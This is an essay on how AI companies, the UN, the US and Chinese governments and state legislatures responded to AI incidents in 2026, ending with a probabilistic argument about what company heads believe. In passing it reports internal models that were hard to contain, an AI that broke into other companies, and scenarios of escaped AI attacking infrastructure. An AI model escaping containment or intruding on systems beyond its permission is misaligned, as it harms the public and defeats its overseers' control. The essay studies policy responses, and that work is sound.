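Critics disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's effort to build superintelligence pushes others to race too, and that even its safety standards are "woefully inadequate". A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. Both can be true, since a company may make real sacrifices that are too small for the danger.

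Many of the people who know these systems best doubt that the companies have done enough. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and they have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

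Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it might do little against a runaway AI, which could start inside the company that built it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra similarly kept the model from customers, which is a weaker precaution than turning it off.

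### What governments agreed

World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations General Assembly in September. On 21 September a UN-backed panel of scientists warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that declared people must keep control of AI. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

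Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) mentions these events. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, welcomed the mood and asked for much more. He wanted every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous research and bar companies that break the rules from its market.

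The declaration shows that many leaders share the motive the everyday argument assumes. But neither Finland nor Norway has a company that trains the leading models, so they have little to lose by restraining such companies. Most of those companies are in the United States, whose president said no. Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

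Trump has been more willing to deal with China alone. After he and Xi held a three-day summit in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

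It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising one "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising one "in November 2026". By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later, Xi said their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a round of the dialogue.

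A working channel could still prevent a disaster. If an escaped American AI attacked Chinese power stations, Chinese generals might take it for an act of war, and a quick call could persuade them otherwise. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the original hotline in June 1963, eight months after a similar scare, the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline agreement limited no weapons, but within two months the same governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so an agreement to talk is sometimes soon followed by an agreement to stop something.

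However, the caller has to know what happened. If a company takes two months to notice what its model did, its government can't warn anyone in time. A government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals how capable its newest AI is.

On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. It goes further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

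Keeping officers in the chain of command would make an AI-assisted coup harder, but it would do less against a system that has stopped obeying orders. An officer who approves whatever the AI recommends adds little protection. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

At home, Trump chose a voluntary approach. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the safety standards that he and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed on 29 September. According to Amodei, this White House accord recommends steps similar to letting outside evaluators into every company. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while a company that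 invites evaluators in voluntarily can later ask them to leave.

### Laws and bills

American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will be the first to require yearly independent audits, though the audits don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

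These laws are binding, unlike the White House accord, but the penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

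The laws may also not cover the kind of warning seen in 2026. California's definition of a critical incident includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody, or a false tip to the police, would probably not count under that heading. The reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers an incident, so it doesn't make the company discover incidents sooner.

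Part of the argument in Congress is over who should bear the burden of proof. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

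Six weeks later Amodei proposed stricter rules. Ortutay reports that he suggested blocking the training or release of any model that reaches certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, whereas the leaked bill did not require evaluators to be licensed. He wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

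A government that must prove in court that a catastrophe is imminent will let through nearly every system whose safety is in doubt, like the leader in the earlier example who goes ahead unless danger is more likely than not. Today's tests are so unreliable that a court would seldom see convincing proof of danger before the danger had arrived. Requiring a company to show first that its safety has kept up would hold doubtful systems back until it had done so.

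Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift after the midterm elections. In early December, though, the AI measures closest to passing in Congress were stricter controls on chip exports to China, which lawmakers were considering as part of the annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026).

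### Who can stop a system

Sorting the year's measures by what they can do gives a clearer picture than listing them by date.

| Measure | Who can enforce it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | OpenAI | Stopped some training, now over |
| OpenAI's shelved model, September | OpenAI | Stopped one release |
| Anthropic's delay, November to January | Anthropic | Postpones one training run |
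| Order on two Anthropic models, June | US government | Cut off foreigners' access |
| Chip rule, November | US government | Limits the computing power Chinese companies can rent |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The states | Require safety plans, incident reports and (in Illinois) audits |
| Outside evaluators, September | Anthropic | Let outsiders inspect its work |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September | Nobody | Would let the two governments share information |
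| Declaration of 22 countries, September | Nobody | Promises human control |
| White House accord, September | Nobody | Promises safety standards |
| Agreement on military AI, November | Nobody | Promises human involvement |

Only the first five measures stop or limit anything. Three of these are decisions by a company about its own models, and the company can reverse them at any time. The other two are legally binding, but both aim to keep AI from foreigners. No government on this list has given itself a new power to halt a dangerous system at home.

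This fits the view that leaders see AI more as a valuable tool than as a rival. The American government acted fast and with legal force when it feared that another country might benefit from AI, but relied on promises when it feared that AI might escape everyone's control.

The table doesn't show what governments could do in an emergency. The American government could presumably close a data centre, but somebody would first have to tell officials which one, and officials would then have to improvise with laws written for other purposes.

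### Fast reactions that seldom bind

Optimists can point to how quickly people reacted. The most common story of AI disaster, in which people don't notice the danger or ignore it, already looks wrong. OpenAI announced its first pause 19 days after Anthropic's first disclosure, and within nine weeks of that disclosure the subject had reached the Security Council, a summit between the two most powerful leaders and a signing ceremony at the White House. By contrast, governments took 13 years to go from the first warnings about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

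The incidents even served in part as Yudkowsky's fire alarm. Amodei urged every leading company to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. After a week in which presidents, scientists and company heads publicly said they were worried, no official had to fear looking foolish for agreeing with them.

Some of these actions had other causes, however. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported on 22 July, before Anthropic disclosed any of its incidents, that the talks between the United States and China came out of a summit in May. The Chinese commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the September trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed his state's in July. Anthropic did not attribute its November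 delay to an incident, though Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack as one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down.

With those set aside, the clearest responses to the incidents are OpenAI's pauses, METR's reviews, Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators and to take its internal tests off the live internet, and probably some of the speeches at the United Nations. The White House accord came amid the same alarm. These are real changes, but the companies made most of them.

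Pessimists can say this is roughly what they predicted. Most of them expected leaders to react to an AI that broke into other companies, but to do so late, weakly, or in ways that barely hurt their position in the race. In June, before most of this happened, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). The comparison fits legislatures better than governments as a whole, since presidents made agreements within weeks while binding laws took much longer.

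A law can be adequate when it passes and too weak by the time it takes effect. Illinois will begin its audits about 18 months after its governor signed the law. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage an AI incident can do grows tenfold each year. A rule designed for the incidents of July 2026 would then apply to incidents about 30 times as harmful in January 2028. If the damage only doubles each year, they would be about three times as harmful, and the same law might still be adequate.

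### Does mild action mean a small danger?

Sceptics point out that nobody died in the incidents of 2026 and that the damage was small. Several incidents began with an ordinary mistake in setting up a test, and the remedy was to disconnect the tests from the internet. Sceptics argue that small measures are a sensible response to a small danger, and that leaders might do more if the danger were greater. Since no runaway AI has yet appeared, they don't take the lack of binding rules as evidence that elites would fail to stop one.

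That is a fair objection to anyone who treats 2026 as a full rehearsal. It is less comforting if the largest danger arrives suddenly, because people would have to prepare while the incidents still looked small. An official who waits for enough damage to justify strict rules is assuming that serious but recoverable incidents will come first.

Another sceptical argument rests on how the heads of AI companies behave. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied on the fast.ai website in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They inferred that signatories who go on building AI must not think the danger is near. On this view, perhaps nobody else should be alarmed either, because the people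 building these systems know the most about them.

The usual reply is that a race would produce the same behavior. In the two-country game, a leader who expects her rival to build should build too, even if she thinks ruin is quite likely. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Some invented numbers show how much the race weakens the inference. Suppose we think it equally likely that a company head does or doesn't believe the danger is near. Without a race, 95% of those who don't believe it would keep building, but only 10% of those who do. If he keeps building, the chance that he believes the danger is near falls to

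0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 10%.

So without a race, the sceptics' inference is strong. But suppose there is a race, and 80% of those who believe in the danger also keep building. The chance that he believes in it then falls only from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.475), or about 46%, so his decision to keep building is almost no evidence about what he believes.

By the same logic, a costly delay should count as evidence that someone thinks the danger is near, because fewer people would choose it. Suppose 30% of those who think the danger is near would delay a model by six weeks, and only 10% of the others would. A delay then raises the chance that the person thinks the danger is near from 50% to 75%. But companies can also gain from looking careful. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals become more interested in a practice once candidates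 cite it. If 25% of those who don't think the danger is near would delay for such reasons, the chance rises only to about 55%.

The fast.ai argument also leaves out a third possibility, that a company head thinks the danger is near but believes he can manage it. Amodei says this is his own view, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely. If he is sincere, he may be right that the danger is manageable, or he may be underestimating it, which would be an example of the winner's curse.

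We can learn more about what leaders believe from choices that the race hardly affects. Requiring every developer to closely monitor its test systems and report what those systems do would slow nobody much, and it would apply equally to all American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their own tests, and three states require some reporting, but Congress has not made monitoring and reporting a national requirement. Disputes over state powers, lobbying and a slow legislature explain this better than fear of China does. Many legislators may also still not think the danger is serious.
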